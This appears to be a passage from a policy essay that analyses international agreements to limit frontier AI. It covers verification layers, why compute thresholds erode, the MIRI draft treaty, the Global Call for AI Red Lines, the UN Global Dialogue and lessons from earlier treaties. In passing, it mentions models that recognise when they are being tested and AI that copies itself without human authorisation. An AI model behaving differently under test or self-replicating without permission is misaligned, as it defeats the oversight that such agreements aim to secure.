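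No single verification method has to be very good. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in chips, network monitors, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Suppose three of these each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others. A cheater would escape all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of detection would be about 66%. That would be enough for the first case in the model, where d had to exceed 0.6. Two such layers would give 51%, enough for a state that was more afraid.

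Assuming that these checks would fail independently is optimistic, though. A state that hid an entire data centre would evade both the network monitors and the power sensors, because nobody would have installed them there. Interviews with declared staff wouldn't help much. To find undeclared sites, an agreement would depend mostly on intelligence agencies and people willing to talk.

Even a good inspection system would miss some things. A laboratory could work on better training methods with a few computers and a whiteboard without inspectors noticing, and inspectors can't follow every copy of a model's weights. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, inspectors might also confirm that every developer had obeyed a rule that didn't make anyone safer, such as one requiring tests that models can recognise as tests.

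### Why limits on compute wear out

Governments would limit compute because they can't limit ability directly, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. The paper proposes banning training runs above 10^24 calculations but letting people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. If these limits stayed fixed, people could train more capable models within them each year.

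The exemption looks safe now but would become less so as training gets more efficient. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take almost five years to do 10^24 calculations. After five years of threefold annual gains, training an equally capable model would take only 1/243 as many calculations, which the same 16 chips could do in about a week.

The parties could lower the limit each year to keep up. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the proposal now requires any approval. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies, and a few years later perhaps home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make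 a limit obsolete before the parties met to revise it.

Developers can also spread a training run over several smaller data centres. Harack and colleagues assume this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

Published weights are a separate problem, because a limit on training doesn't restrict models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the proposed limit. Its users can adapt it with a tiny fraction of that. They can also get better answers from many models by letting them compute for longer, which a training limit doesn't restrict either. If someone published a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would be far more intrusive. Scher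 and colleagues conclude that a halt has to come before such a model exists. Their argument is sound if such a model is close, but nobody knows how close it is, so governments would have to accept the drawbacks of a halt without knowing whether it was years too early or already too late.

A compute limit is still useful for a while. It could give researchers time to look for a better measure, and it would give inspectors something definite to check in the meantime. But an agreement that depends on a compute limit needs a quick way to revise the limit and an honest estimate of when it will stop working.

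### Three proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for a binding agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about AI far more intelligent than humans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised in September 2025, is shorter and has much wider support. More than 300 prominent people back it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Guterres asked for less than either proposal when he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026.

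| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | MIRI draft | Guterres's common baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it ban? | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose, such as AI control of nuclear launches or self-copying without permission | New training runs above 10^24 calculations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Nothing specific for frontier models |
| Who would check? | National regulators, and an international technical body | Inspectors from a coalition of states, and each state's own intelligence services | Not specified, but with common methods |
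| Who must join? | All countries in the end, though a willing group could start | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | All UN member states |

The Global Call asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It doesn't endorse any particular line, which helps explain how 300 people could sign it. Even a specific ban, such as one on AI that copies itself "without explicit human authorization", would leave somebody to decide whether an engineer who told an agent to "do whatever it takes" had authorised the copy. The campaign replies that scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together. It reports that the same six areas came up independently in each of its six workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

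This is a fair defence of a petition, but agreement on six headings among participants in workshops about red lines is only a modest start. The campaign also counts UNESCO's 2021 recommendation as an existing red line against mass surveillance, but China adopted it along with the other member states and still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Less than a month before the call's deadline, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for.

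MIRI's draft has the opposite problem, because it is very clear about what it would cost. Developers would need approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations, and nobody could make a larger one. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory, and governments would restrict some research into better training methods. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger steps to disrupt a project. All this might last for decades. (An earlier draft by others, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), adapted principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar purpose.)

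No major government wants this, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that governments could start with confidence-building measures and adopt the rest in stages, and that opinions would change if leaders understood the danger. In terms of the model, they are counting on R to rise. They also think both superpowers must take part from the start. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

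*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a more basic question about the case for such a treaty. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that MIRI's draft starts from, argues at length that superintelligence would be fatal, but much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now. The draft fills part of this gap by comparing a halt with alternatives such as better defences and a shorter pause, but it explicitly doesn't try to prove that developers will fail to make superintelligence safe. A reader who thinks the chance of disaster is far below the draft's example of 10% could reasonably find decades of restrictions on research unjustified.

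Governments could also abuse the system. Authoritarian governments already like to track researchers and centralise computers. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race is worse, since it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument assumes that superintelligence is near and that those few people could control it. If it is neither near nor controllable, the surveillance would do harm for little benefit.

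In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world and "protects no one". In September he added that the leading countries must share information about new safety risks within a multilateral framework for managing them.

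Some critics can object that such an agreement is too weak, because it contains no limit that a developer could break. Others can object that it goes too far, since the Trump administration sees even talks of this kind as a step towards global governance. Supporters can answer with Costa Rica's case for interoperability. The country's technology minister opened the safety discussion in Geneva by saying that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to show that people are applying them, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

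Even that is harder than it sounds. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the same meeting that the company had tried and failed to use AI to match up different countries' rules. "Transparency" in one international standard meant that a company could explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement without meeting the other. To set common baselines, governments would at least have to settle such differences, and inspectors under any stricter agreement would need them settled too.

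Other governments are trying to go further without waiting for the superpowers. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, reported in September that Germany, Canada and others had called for such a body, an idea similar to one from Anthropic, and that the United States had not joined them. The Global Call offers some encouragement, noting that determined groups of smaller countries produced binding treaties against landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017 although the largest military powers refused to join. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty, and it has not removed any warheads. Twenty countries with few frontier developers could likewise write an excellent AI treaty that the leading AI countries don't join and that doesn't change what their developers do.

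### What past treaties suggest

The Global Call also cites the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that governments can agree on binding rules when the danger is great enough. But the two treaties had very different results.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article on why environmental treaties usually fail. Incentives explain much of the success. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if no other country did, mostly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. In the model's terms, R was larger than G for the most important member. The treaty also made joining cheaper than staying out by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members, giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply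 and soon adding a fund to pay their costs.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol could be detected from air measurements. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11, a banned gas, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. A secret AI training run would not show up in such measurements. An AI agreement could more easily copy the protocol's trade restrictions, because few companies make advanced chips. Members could sell chips only to countries that accepted inspection. That would give most governments a strong reason to join, but it would work less well on China, which is trying to make its own chips.

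The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. People make the same two arguments against inspecting AI developers.

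The Biological Weapons Convention did some good. Almost every country has joined, and no government today openly defends having such weapons. But the chance of detecting a violation, d, was close to zero, and the Soviet leadership apparently thought the weapons were worth the risk to its own people. A red line on dangerous AI research with no inspectors would have a similar problem, since a laboratory that breaks it can look just like one that doesn't. The *Global Call* cites a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

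It is possible to support almost any conclusion about treaties by picking two or three famous ones. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the evidence more broadly in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), published in PNAS. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, but most of the others, on subjects such as human rights and the environment, did not.

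Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make those other treaties more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman suggest using them more. The finding counts against both the Global Dialogue's approach and AI treaties without penalties, such as the Council of Europe's. But governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already plan to keep, so the finding is not conclusive. Adding penalties to an AI treaty might only persuade the United States or China to stay out. The review also covers only treaties that somebody had studied, although *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly suggests that it covers all 250,000 in existence.

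Trade agreements may do well partly because a country can answer a broken promise with tariffs within months, without waiting for an international body to act. An AI agreement would need an equally quick response, such as an agreed right to suspend chip sales or withdraw from part of the deal. The PNAS review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments and officials considered normal, and less through long legal processes. Regular contact between testers and regulators could therefore do some good before any treaty exists, provided the United States and China both take part.
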